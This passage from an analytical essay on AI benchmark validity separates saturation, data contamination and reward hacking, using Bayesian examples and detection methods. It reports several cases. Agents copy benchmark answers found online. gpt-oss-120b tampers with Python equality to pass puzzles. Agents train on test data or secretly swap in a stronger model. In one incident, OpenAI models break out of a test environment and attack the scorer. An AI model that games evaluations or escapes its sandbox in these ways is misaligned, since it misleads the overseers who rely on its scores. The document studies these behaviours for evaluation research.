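Question-and-answer benchmarks are exposed in a simpler way, because a search can return the question together with its answer. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI looked for this in three search agents made by Perplexity. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, for about 3.4% of the questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, and 2% to 4% on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. In one log, an agent compared its own answer with the one in the dataset and submitted the dataset's.

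When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, lookup added about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam (0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5). That gain is small, though Han and colleagues note that only 2.2 points separated OpenAI's o3 from its o4-mini on this benchmark. On GPQA, the agents did no better on the affected questions than on the others. Most of those questions didn't require the web, since scores hardly changed when the researchers turned search off.

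These figures cover only Hugging Face. The detector flagged addresses on that site that contained the benchmark's name, so it missed answers on blogs, in papers and elsewhere. Han and colleagues also limited the search to pages older than the benchmark, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. The drop could come from losing access to newer copies of the questions or from losing useful recent pages that have nothing to do with the benchmark.

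Looking up answers much more often can have almost as little effect on the score. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built BenchJack, tested Google's Gemini Deep Research on 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. For 60 of the questions, the agent visited a page that contained both the question and the correct answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. Because it missed only three questions without search, the leaked answers could raise its score by at most three percentage points.

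The same researchers report that lookup can inflate scores by up to 4% on a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure is probably too high for answer lookup alone. It seems to be the difference between the 24.8% that the agent they tested, Tongyi Deep Research, scored on all 149 questions and the 20.8% it scored on those where its searches returned no sign of the benchmark. This comparison assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard. The researchers also detected an explicit answer for only 3 of the 149 questions, which could add only about 2 points to the score.

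BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions, tests how well an agent can search the web, so looking things up is the intended ability. Lookup is objectionable when the agent finds the benchmark's own answers instead of the evidence. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a better detection system flagged 11 questions that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again, and the agents still got 8 of the 11 right. The score fell by about a quarter of a point, from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered it by almost 0.9 points.

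Anthropic also flagged 11 questions for the smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it answered only 5 of them correctly once the leaks were gone. Its score fell by about half a point, roughly twice the larger model's drop, presumably because it could solve fewer of the questions without looking up the answers.

### Answers that the model didn't look for

In all these cases, the model found the answer itself, but sometimes the harness, the software that runs the agent, supplies it. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues used an AI auditor to examine 364 runs from the entry that led the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard in March 2026, with a score of 81.8%. The harness had placed a file of instructions in the test environment. For one task, the file contained the right answer and a note that an earlier attempt had failed because it gave the wrong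 one. The agent submitted the answer from the file and treated the match between the two as verification.

To estimate the effect, the researchers replaced the result of every run that referred to such a file with the result of the next-best entry that used the same model. The score fell to 71.7%, and the entry dropped from 1st place to 14th. This estimate is rough because the files clearly contained the exact answers for only two tasks, and the researchers saw only the parts that appeared in the published runs. In other cases the files may have held ordinary advice, and a better-designed harness might legitimately beat the next-best entry.

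This is acquired contamination if we judge by what the model knew about the answer, although the model did nothing to get it. "Reward hacking" fits less well, because an agent that follows its instructions hasn't exploited anything. Stein and colleagues call it cheating by the developer. The distinction affects the penalty. Terminal-Bench gives a run no credit if the model found the solution online, but it treats cheating as a separate offence and removes the whole submission.

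### Which remedy stops which shortcut

Suppose a programmer fixes a bug in November 2026 and a tester turns it into a benchmark item the same week. A model whose training data ends in June 2026 can't have memorized the fix. But if the model can reach the project's website during the test, it can copy the fix as easily as it could copy one from 2019. Now suppose the tester instead uses a bug fixed in 2019 and seals the test environment so that the model can't look anything up. The model may well have memorized that fix during training.

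| Remedy | Recall from training | Answer lookup | Grader gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items with solutions online | Prevents it | No effect | No effect |
| Sealing off the web and project history | No effect | Prevents it | Little effect |
| A better grader | No effect | No effect | Prevents it |

New items can also prevent lookup, but only while their solutions stay offline. Blocking web access doesn't stop a harness from supplying the answers, so a tester also has to inspect the files that come with the agent.

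Cutting off web access doesn't stop models from answering benchmark questions from memory, but replacing the questions with newer ones can. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) is a counterpart to BrowseComp with questions about information too recent for the models to have learned in training. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that nine models without any tools answered between 11% and 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions, and fewer than 2% of the new ones. Some of the remembered answers may come from leaked copies of BrowseComp and others from ordinary knowledge of the facts, and testing without tools can't separate the two.

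Testers can't fully isolate an agent in a web search benchmark, because it needs access to the web. They have to block known copies of the answers and read the records of each run. Telling the agent not to cheat is a weaker safeguard. Angulo and colleagues don't count it as a control at all, arguing that a tester can't certify a result by relying on the tested model to obey.

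## Why does finding one cause not establish another?

Evidence for saturation, contamination or reward hacking is usually only weak evidence for either of the others, and sometimes it is no evidence at all. The three are easily confused because they all count against a score. A critic who shows that a benchmark is saturated may conclude that models memorised its answers, and one who catches a model gaming a grader may conclude that the answers leaked too.

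### The mistake in print

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K show "score saturation, where models achieve near-perfect performance by memorizing correct answers during training". Read literally, this makes memorising part of the definition of saturation. It is a passing remark in a survey of reward design, but the survey gives some evidence just before it. Some models that did well on GSM8K did badly on a new Hungarian school exam, and changing the numbers in GSM8K questions lowered scores.

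That evidence suggests familiarity helped, but it doesn't show how much of a near-perfect score depended on it. Saturation adds very little evidence, because current models would probably have reached the top of both benchmarks anyway. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, so it should be able to solve school word problems without remembering the answers.

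Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make a broader version of the mistake in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, which argues that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They review evidence of leaks, including a finding that some commercial models could guess wrong options that researchers had hidden from them. They first conclude that not every high score is contaminated, but that "contamination can rarely be ruled out". Two paragraphs later, they attribute good benchmark performance in general to training data that contains much of the test data, although being unable to rule out a cause doesn't establish it. The general claim also fails on problems that had no known answer. Astra solved two of the Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, so it had no published solutions to memorise.

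Sometimes a single statistic is used to address both saturation and contamination. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes weighting each benchmark by how well it separates recent top scorers, and presents this as a way to suppress "saturated or contaminated benchmarks" automatically. This works for saturation, but whether it works for contamination depends on which models trained on the leaked answers. Suppose five models all score 90% on a benchmark, and then one of them trains on leaked answers and rises to 99%. The gap between first and fifth place grows from 0 to 9 points, so the scheme would give the contaminated benchmark more weight. The weight would fall only if the leak reached all the leading models and brought their scores closer together.

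A definition can also merge two causes. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), AI agents are given another model to train further and are judged by that model's benchmark score. The paper uses "reward hacking" broadly enough to include data contamination. This is reasonable here because an agent that trains on test questions hacks its own reward, while the separate model it produces is contaminated. But the single label covers different failures. On BFCL, a benchmark of how well models call software functions, the agent GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on a published subset named "train" that held the evaluation data, often without recognising the problem. A better name for the subset might have prevented that, but it would not stop an agent from secretly substituting a stronger model, which *PostTrainBench* also counts as reward hacking.

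*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, offers a more careful inference. Half of its 1,000 tasks are public, together with their reference solutions, and half are private. Most models scored higher on the public half, by as much as 9.6 points. The paper treats this pattern as "an audit signal rather than evidence of contamination", even though a leak is the obvious suspicion.

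That caution is justified, because for a model that passes 60% of the tasks, two random halves of 500 could easily differ by 6 points through chance alone. The average gap also varied by developer, from 3.8 points for open-source models to 8.4 for OpenAI's. An easier public half would tend to raise every model's gap, so it doesn't readily explain this variation. Exposure might explain it, but so might one company's models tending to pass the same tasks.

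### From saturation to contamination or hacking

A new benchmark can be saturated on the day it comes out. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The team at Google wrote new questions between May and July 2026 and kept only those that at least one model of the time got wrong. They tested 18 models, 16 of which were released after the writing ended. The five best scored between 96.1% and 97.8% on a single try. With the full number of items in the formula given earlier, R is about 1.6, so those five models are statistically alike as well as close to the maximum score.

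Better models are enough to explain the scores. The questions had been run on several companies' models during selection, so nobody can rule out exposure entirely, but no public copy existed for a web crawler to collect. Familiar material even led the models to some wrong answers. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the detail the designers had changed.

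A benchmark can saturate without reward hacking. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, saturated once leading models regularly scored above 90%. A model taking it without tools only returns a letter, so it can't edit a test file, search the web or interfere with the grader. It may still find a shortcut in the items, and Akhtar and colleagues cite research in which models picked the right option without reading the question. This inflates the score, but the remedy is to write better options, because a stricter grader would still accept the same letter.

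### From contamination to saturation or hacking

Olmo 3 is the clearest case of contamination without saturation, since it scored only 36.9% on ZebraLogic even though about half of the test items had leaked. Even a leak with a large effect may help only one model, which widens the gap between the leading models' scores.

Schaeffer and colleagues produced contamination without reward hacking when they deliberately added the MATH test set to training data. Their small models had no tools and did not exploit any gap in the grading. Even a perfect grader would have accepted the memorised solutions, because they were correct.

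Memorization can even make reward hacking less likely. A model that has memorized the correct fix for a bug can pass the tests by submitting that fix, without having to exploit a flaw in them.

Pan and colleagues discuss a case in which researchers trained several models with spurious rewards, including random ones. The mathematics scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose sharply, while OLMo2 and Llama 3 gained less. A purely random reward doesn't favour any behaviour over another, so it has no loophole to exploit, even though a score that rises under a broken reward might suggest hacking. Pan and colleagues attribute Qwen's larger gain to benchmark questions in its pretraining data. That is also an inference, but it rests on a comparison between models trained with the same rewards.

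### From hacking to contamination or saturation

*ImpossibleBench* shows that hacking doesn't require contamination, because its altered items have no correct solution to remember. A model may have learned a trick, such as redefining equality, from code in its training data, but contamination means having seen the item or its answer.

Reward hacking can look like contamination. An agent that submits a table of stored outputs, as one did in the compiler task described earlier, can look as if it memorised the tests in training. But that agent could run the visible tests throughout its work, so it didn't need to have seen them before. The table alone wouldn't be enough to tell whether the cause was reward hacking or contamination.

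Reward hacking also occurs on tests that are far from saturated. On a set of 250 hard Python puzzles, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b passed some by tampering with Python, for example by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. More than a tenth of its apparent solutions were exploits. With the exploits removed, the four best of about 80 models scored between 56.4% and 63.5%, well below the maximum and spread over about seven points.

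This combination should be common, because hacking can raise a model's score most on items it can't solve, and a hard benchmark has more of those. Most of the models hardly hacked the puzzles, so the exploits raised only a few scores, which tends to spread models' scores apart instead of bunching them together.

### The case for the inference

Despite these counterexamples, saturation, contamination and reward hacking could still be related through a benchmark's age. Once a benchmark has been public for five years, it has had time to spread through training data, developers and models have had time to find gaps in its grader, and several generations of models have had time to master it. All three problems would then become more common with age, even if none caused another.

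Akhtar and colleagues hypothesised that contamination speeds up saturation. They expected public benchmarks to saturate faster than private ones because models would memorise the public questions, but they had too few private benchmarks to test this.

Akhtar and colleagues found that the 40 benchmarks with documented quality problems were more saturated than the 20 without. Contamination is one of those problems, but so are wrong answers in the key, ambiguous questions and unstable test set-ups. The 40 were also older, averaging 51.5 months against 30.9. Models may have exploited the flaws, designers may have learned to build better tests, or researchers may have looked harder for flaws in older tests. Akhtar and colleagues say their data can't show the direction of the relationship.

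Leaks and exploits can also cause saturation directly. The planted copies of MATH pushed scores close to the maximum, and so did BenchJack's exploits. If every leading developer trained on the same leak, or every leading model used the same exploit, their scores would cluster near the maximum.

Perhaps the best argument concerns the last few points of a benchmark score. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items. A model that passes 800 items by answering correctly fails 200, and a quarter of those are faulty. If it improves to 940, it fails only 60, and 50 of those are faulty. It can't score above 950 by answering correctly.

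A score of 98% on this benchmark would therefore be strong evidence that something was wrong, since the model must have matched at least 30 incorrect answers. It might have memorised the key, looked it up or tampered with the grader, but it might also have guessed luckily or made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key. The score doesn't show which of these happened, and it doesn't cast doubt on the first 950 passes, all of which the model could have earned.

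The selection process for *Humanity's First Exam* shows that many of the questions models fail can be faulty. Kelly and colleagues started with questions that models had missed and removed those that people found hard, which left 251 groups of related questions. They then audited these groups and discarded 115 of them (46%) for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task.

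*The Benchmark Ceiling*, however, suggests that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate. If so, late gains on sound, hard items are less likely to come from a leak than early gains on easy ones. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure the difference.

### What saturation adds to the odds

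Bayes' rule gives the probability that a benchmark is contaminated (C) once we learn that it is saturated (S):

P(C | S) = P(S | C) × P(C) / [P(S | C) × P(C) + P(S | not C) × P(not C)]

Suppose that half of all benchmarks are contaminated, and that saturation occurs in 60% of the contaminated ones and 45% of the clean ones. These numbers are invented, but they give saturation a real connection with contamination. The result is:

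P(C | S) = 0.60 × 0.50 / (0.60 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50) ≈ 0.57

In a hypothetical set of 200 benchmarks, 100 are contaminated and 100 are clean. If 60 of the contaminated benchmarks and 45 of the clean ones are saturated, learning that a benchmark is saturated raises the probability that it is contaminated from 50% to only 57%. If only 10% of benchmarks were contaminated and the saturation rates stayed the same, the probability would rise from 10% to about 13%.

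How strongly saturation suggests contamination depends on the ratio of the two saturation rates, here 60 to 45, or 1.33. Raising the probability of contamination from 50% to 95% would require a ratio of 19. If 60% of contaminated benchmarks were saturated, only about 3% of clean ones could be. That might be realistic for models too weak to pass the test without having seen it. If one of Schaeffer and colleagues' small models had scored 95% on MATH, contamination would have been by far the best explanation, since the clean versions solved almost nothing. As models improve, they also saturate clean benchmarks, so the ratio moves towards 1 and the same near-perfect score becomes much weaker evidence of contamination.

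Even the modest rise to 57% may disappear once we know the benchmark's age. Suppose that 90 of the 200 benchmarks are old and 110 are new, and that 80% of the old ones and 30% of the new ones are saturated, whether or not they are contaminated:

| Group | Contaminated | Clean | Share contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All old benchmarks | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| Old and saturated | 48 | 24 | 67% |
| All new benchmarks | 40 | 70 | 36% |
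| New and saturated | 12 | 21 | 36% |

The totals are the same as before, with 60 saturated benchmarks among the contaminated and 45 among the clean. But within each age group, saturated benchmarks are no more or less likely to be contaminated than unsaturated ones. Saturation only suggested that a benchmark was old, and a critic can look up the release date instead. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, saturation was weak evidence even of age, because old benchmarks were only somewhat more likely to be saturated than new ones.

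Contamination can also be likely but have little effect on a score. MATH-500 is saturated and, according to Akhtar and colleagues, contaminated. The best model scored 99.2% on it. If half of the items had leaked to that model and were as difficult as the rest, the leak could have added at most 0.8 points, by the limit derived earlier.

### Ruling one cause out

The reverse mistake is to reason by elimination. For example, a developer shows that a benchmark's items were not in the training data and concludes that the score reflects the model's ability. This conclusion follows only if the check is reliable and no explanation other than ability remains, and usually neither is true.

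A clean result from a contamination detector does not rule out contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) examines ten detection methods and reports that reinforcement learning can conceal contamination. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies that found no method consistently reliable. Suppose a detector catches 60% of contaminated models and never raises a false alarm. If a model had a 50% chance of being contaminated before the test, a clean result lowers that chance only to 29%.

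Suppose, though, that the developer really has excluded a leak. A model has scored 15 points more than anyone expected, and an analyst had given these invented probabilities for the main reason:

| Main reason for the extra points | Before | After excluding a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked items | 40% | 0% |
| Reward hacking | 20% | 33% |
| Extra attempts or selective reporting | 15% | 25% |
| Lenient grading | 10% | 17% |
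| Greater ability | 15% | 25% |

Ruling out the leak makes greater ability more likely, but it raises the probability of every other remaining explanation in the same proportion, so ability is still less likely than reward hacking.

Extra attempts alone can raise a score substantially. Kelly and colleagues asked each question six times and calculated the chance that at least one of four tries would be right. This raised Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's score from 68.7% to 83.6%, but GPT-6.2 Astra's only from 97.8% to 97.9%, because Astra rarely failed the first time. Allowing four tries therefore cut the difference between the models roughly in half, without any leak or exploit.

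Scores also depend on other test conditions, such as reasoning effort. Kelly and colleagues' strictest measure requires a model to answer four versions of a question correctly, four times each. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on it at high reasoning effort and 63.1% at low effort. The higher score is legitimate, but comparing it with a rival's low-effort score would be misleading. Readers often can't check for this, because only 13% of the documents that Angulo and colleagues audited fully reported the harness, the number of attempts and the other details of how much effort the tester allowed.

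Selective reporting inflates scores through luck. If a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a model on 500 items, and each has an 80% chance of passing any item, the best will score about 83% on average, assuming that their results vary independently. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated testing on the same held-out questions as one way information about a test can reach a model, and this can happen without any test data in training. Landgrebe and Smith cite research which found that some companies privately tested many variants on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, and published only the best. Readers have little way to detect such luck if papers don't report uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

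A lenient grader can raise a score even if no model tries to exploit it. AI judges tend to favour long answers and can be swayed by citations and formatting, so a model that habitually writes that way benefits without changing its behaviour. Finding such errors requires checking the answers that the judge marked correct. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a second AI model reviewed the answers that the judge had marked wrong and found that about 3% might have been defensible. That review is good evidence that the judge was not too strict, but it doesn't measure how often the judge accepted wrong answers.

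Ruling out reward hacking doesn't rule out contamination either. Poolside reviewed the runs in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* for models that copied fixes from a project's git history or searched the web for them. A model that recited a fix from its training data would have done neither, so a clean review of the runs provides almost no evidence about contamination in training.

### Several causes at once

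Finding one cause doesn't exclude the others either. Suppose that contamination inflates 300 of 1,000 benchmark scores and hacking inflates 200, and that the two occur independently, so 60 scores are inflated by both. Hacking then affects 200 of the 440 inflated scores, or 45%. If an investigator finds that one of these inflated scores is contaminated, the probability that it involves hacking falls from 45% to 20%, because 60 of the 300 contaminated scores also involve hacking.

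Finding the leak does make hacking less likely, because the leak already explains why the score looked too high. But the probability falls only to 20%, the rate of hacking among all 1,000 scores, so hacking is still as likely as it would be for a score picked at random. If a score is 15 points higher than expected and the leak accounts for only 6 of them, there is still a reason to look for another cause.

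The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of their test environment shows why investigators should keep looking after they find one cause. According to Angulo and colleagues, OpenAI first said that the breach had reached an answer key, while an independent investigation found that the attack was aimed at the scoring system. In both accounts, the models also obtained answers by a different route during the same runs. An investigator who stopped after finding the attack on the scorer could have repaired the scorer and left that other route open.

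## Which tests can tell the three apart?

A score alone can't show how a model earned it, but a tester can change one condition, such as the items or the model's web access, and see whether the score changes. For example, removing web access lowers the score of a model that copies published fixes, but not of one that recites those fixes from training. Other tests examine the model itself or the record of its run.

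The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the high scores. "Mastery" means that a benchmark is saturated because the models can do its tasks.

| Test | Mastery | Recall from training | Answer lookup | Grader gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items of matched difficulty | Score holds | Score falls | Score falls if the new answers are offline | Score holds |
| Reworded items | Score holds | Score often falls | Score mostly holds | Score holds |
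| Items from before and after the training cutoff | Same score on both | Higher score on older items | Same score if all the answers are online | Same score on both |
| Recall probe | Model rarely supplies hidden text | Model often supplies it | Model rarely supplies it | Model rarely supplies it |
| Sealed environment | Score mostly holds | Score holds | Score falls | Score mostly holds |
| Transcript review | Ordinary work | Right answer, sometimes with little work | Searches or copied files | Tampering, or code written for the tests |
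| Hidden tests or human re-marking | Score holds | Score holds | Score holds | Score falls |
| Larger test set | Models may separate | Inflation stays | Inflation stays | Inflation stays |

A score can also fall for reasons not in the table, such as new items that happen to be harder. Most of the work in these tests is ruling out such reasons.

### New items of matched difficulty

The standard example is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems designed to match those in GSM8K, a collection of school word problems that had been public since 2021. A model that had memorised GSM8K answers should do worse on GSM1k.

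This works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. People wrote all the new problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to produce a new one that took a given number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then dropped 170 of these so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

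The team also checked how well the new problems matched the old ones. Nineteen people tried to pick the one new problem out of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen others solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes and averaged 4.1 from the old set and 4.4 from the new one. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed scored about the same on both sets. If anything, the new problems were slightly easier, which would make the measured gaps slightly too small.

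The models with the largest drop scored 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families showed a gap in almost every version and size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or none. A model that solves 80% of problems could show a gap of about 3 points between two sets of 1,205 problems by chance, so a pattern across a whole family is better evidence than one model's result.

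Memorization seems to explain part of the gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. But even models with large gaps solved many of the new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on them and still solved more than half.

The leading models may have had no gap because their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data, or because the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company protected only its largest model from leaks. The second explanation also fits the earlier formula for inflation, since exposure adds almost nothing when a model would have passed anyway. A matched test measures the effect of exposure, so a zero gap is no evidence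 that the model hadn't seen the items.

Later work has found a kind of contamination that this design misses. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on near-duplicates of half the items in MuSR, its accuracy rose by 20 points or more on both halves, so comparing the original items with a matched set of new ones would have shown no gap in accuracy.

Fresh items also become less reliable over time, because they can end up in training data. Zhang and colleagues had to send their problems to companies' servers to test commercial models, so they held back a few unused problems in case the rest leaked. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025. Once a benchmark is public, copies spread quickly to code repositories, forums and derived datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out, and developers then struggle to keep them all out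 of new training data.

If nobody can match the difficulty this carefully, other models can serve as the control. *ConStat* (2024) compares a model's scores on an original benchmark and on a reference version, which may consist of reworded items, synthetic items or a different benchmark for the same task. It then tests whether the model's score drops more than those of a set of reference models. Suppose a model falls from 85% to 75%, while reference models that also scored about 85% fall to 78%. The change of items explains about 7 of the 10 points, and the remaining 3 are a sign of contamination. The test can miss contamination if the reference models trained on the same leaked items, because their scores will drop too.

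### Why a harder successor can't replace a matched set

Researchers often replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, and scores then drop. The size of the drop doesn't measure how much the old scores were inflated, as shown by the examples in Paul's *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference.

The most extreme drop is from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. It can't be read simply as contamination, because ARC-AGI-3 is a different kind of test and, as GPT-6 Astra's results described earlier show, scores on it also depend heavily on the harness. Attributing the whole drop to contamination would mean that almost every pass on ARC-AGI-2 came from leaked answers.

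The drop in score from a benchmark to its successor combines at least three quantities, which a single subtraction can't separate: the inflation in the old score, the extra difficulty of the new items, and the effect of any change in format or grading. Paul also reports a fall from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro. The new items' extra difficulty could account for all 16 points. The drop could also understate the inflation in the Verified score, because models can look up answers on SWE-bench Pro too, as Cursor's audit showed.

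Paul argues that a ranking of models and a claim about their abilities need different evidence. Across 264,761 paraphrased questions, the order of models tested together changed very little. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, stayed above 0.9, which means that at least 95% of pairs of models kept the same order. The order also held between SWE-bench Verified and Pro. A stable ranking helps someone choose between models, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because a leak that added 10 points to every model's score would leave the order unchanged.

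### Rewording the items

Rewording existing problems takes less work than writing new ones, and it leaves the intended answers unchanged. A model that has memorised the wording should lose points, while one that can solve the problems should not. Neither prediction is very reliable. Rewording removed the effect of the leak in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment but not in Singh's, and an unclear paraphrase can make a model fail a problem it could otherwise solve.

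Paul found two models that both scored 100% on the original questions but differed about 40-fold in their sensitivity to paraphrasing. If one lost 0.2 points, for example, the other would have lost 8. The more sensitive model might have memorised the questions, or it might just handle unusual phrasing poorly. A tester could find out by also rewording questions that the model can't have seen. If its score falls just as much on those, memorisation doesn't explain the drop.

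Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, look for the opposite sign, a score that rises when the questions get worse. They use 100 multiple-choice questions and several copies of the same model. In the clean condition, one copy passes the question on as faithfully as it can, and another copy answers it. In the noisy condition, one or more copies each delete part of the question, reword the rest and add irrelevant material before passing it on.

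The noisy versions often produced higher scores than the clean one. Song and colleagues argue that this shouldn't happen consistently on an uncontaminated benchmark, and that the fragments probably reactivate memories of leaked material. A more ordinary explanation is that the five copies together preserve nearly the whole question. If each copy independently drops 30% of the details, the chance that all five drop a given detail is only about 0.2%. The model that answers would then receive the details in five different wordings, possibly with hints from the other copies' reasoning. With only 100 questions, small gains could also be chance. The result would be much stronger evidence of contamination if the same procedure produced no gains on newly written questions.

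### Splitting the items by date or by known exposure

Another test compares a model's scores on existing items from before and after the end of its training data. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites an early example in which GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 older Codeforces programming problems and 0 out of 10 recent ones. If date made no difference, the chance of all ten successes falling in the older group would be 1 in 184,756.

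Scores clearly depended on the problems' dates, but the recent problems may have been harder, since they weren't matched to the older ones for difficulty. A better version of the test uses several models with different training cutoffs and plots their scores by the month the problems were published. Contamination would make each model's score drop around its own cutoff, whereas harder problems would make all the models' scores drop in the same months.

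New items can also contain old material. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) tested six models on ClaimReview2025Q4, a recent collection of claims for fact-checking. It measured how closely the evidence in each model's fact-check resembled the evidence in a human-written one, and set the threshold for contamination after people had judged a sample of 180 claims. Contamination was weaker than on an older benchmark, but every model still exceeded the threshold on some claims. The evidence may have been in the training data before the claim appeared in the collection, but the model and the human fact-checker may also have drawn on the same well-known facts, so similarity suggests contamination without proving it. Training cutoff dates are another weak point, since outsiders usually have only the developer's word for them.

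If researchers know which test items leaked, they can compare a model's scores on those items with its scores on the rest. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) did this for models that answer questions about microscope scans of tissue. One model, WSI-LLaVA, had trained on 92.3% of the patient cases used in a test. Among questions on the same cancer type or in the same category, it scored 3 to 8 points higher on leaked cases than on clean ones. If the leaked and clean cases were otherwise equally difficult, the leak added roughly 3 to 7 points to the total score (0.923 × 3 ≈ 2.8 and 0.923 × 8 ≈ 7.4).

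### Recall probes and contamination detectors

A recall probe, which OpenAI has used on SWE-bench Verified, gives the model part of an item and asks for the rest. The best probes ask for something the model couldn't work out by skill, such as the exact wording of a wrong option. If the model produces it, the item was almost certainly in the training data, but this doesn't show that the model would have failed the item without seeing it in training. Failure to produce the text is only weak evidence that the item wasn't in the training data, because training on an item can make the right answer more likely without enabling the model to recite the text.

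Statistical detectors look for those fainter traces. Most rely on the idea that a model finds text it has trained on less surprising than similar text it hasn't. One item gives too weak a signal, so the detectors combine many. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of them on 25 models:

- LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect items with similar items that the model has never seen, and tests whether the suspect ones look more familiar.
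- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does without unseen items by having another model write artificial ones.
- CoDeC shows the model another item from the same dataset first. This usually helps with unfamiliar material but helps less, or even hurts, with memorised material.

Only 201 of the detectors' 335 verdicts were correct (60%). In one experiment, the researchers took about 2,000 documents from each of several collections whose training and test portions were known, and used each detector to judge whether models of four sizes had trained on them. LLM Dataset Inference was right 28 times out of 32 and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference 12 times. CoDeC was right 16 times, but only because it reported contamination every time and half of the samples were training data.

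LLM Dataset Inference did well there because it had suitable unseen documents for comparison. When the comparison set differs in style or difficulty, that difference can look like a sign of training. Like a GSM1k-style test, the method therefore needs unseen items that closely match the old ones. An auditor who has such items can also measure the inflation directly by comparing scores on the two sets.

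Detectors can also miss a leak that raises scores substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* found that reinforcement learning concealed contamination but left much of the extra score in place. The detectors look for a difference in confidence between seen and unseen questions, and the model had become similarly confident about both. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, by Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, reviewed 50 papers on detection and found that tests for individual items can do no better than random guessing. The 2026 review of 55 studies by Nourbakhsh and colleagues was similarly negative.

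Even a detector that works may have too few items to find a leak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the number of items an audit needs:

m ≈ (2.486 / (α × e))²

Here α is the share of the benchmark that leaked. The detector's strength, e, is the difference between its average scores for seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of its scores for unseen ones. The constant 2.486 gives an 80% chance of catching the leak and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

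With a fairly good detector (e = 0.5), an auditor needs about 2,500 items to detect a leak of 10%, and about 9,900 to detect a leak of 5%. Halving the leak quadruples the number of items needed. On a benchmark of 500 items, the same detector would reliably catch only leaks of about 22% or more. These figures are rough, because when Shihab and colleagues checked the formula against real models, it was inaccurate at the small sample sizes it produced. They now advise simulating the planned test instead.

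A finding of "no contamination" means little unless the auditor also states how large a leak must be for the method to detect it. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting such a result as limited by the method and the auditor's access to the model. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of the training data are still the most reliable evidence.

### Sealed runs and transcripts

Sealing the environment stops a model from looking up answers but not from recalling them. As in Cursor's audit, it may also remove legitimate help. Reading the transcript, which records what the model did, shows whether it looked anything up.

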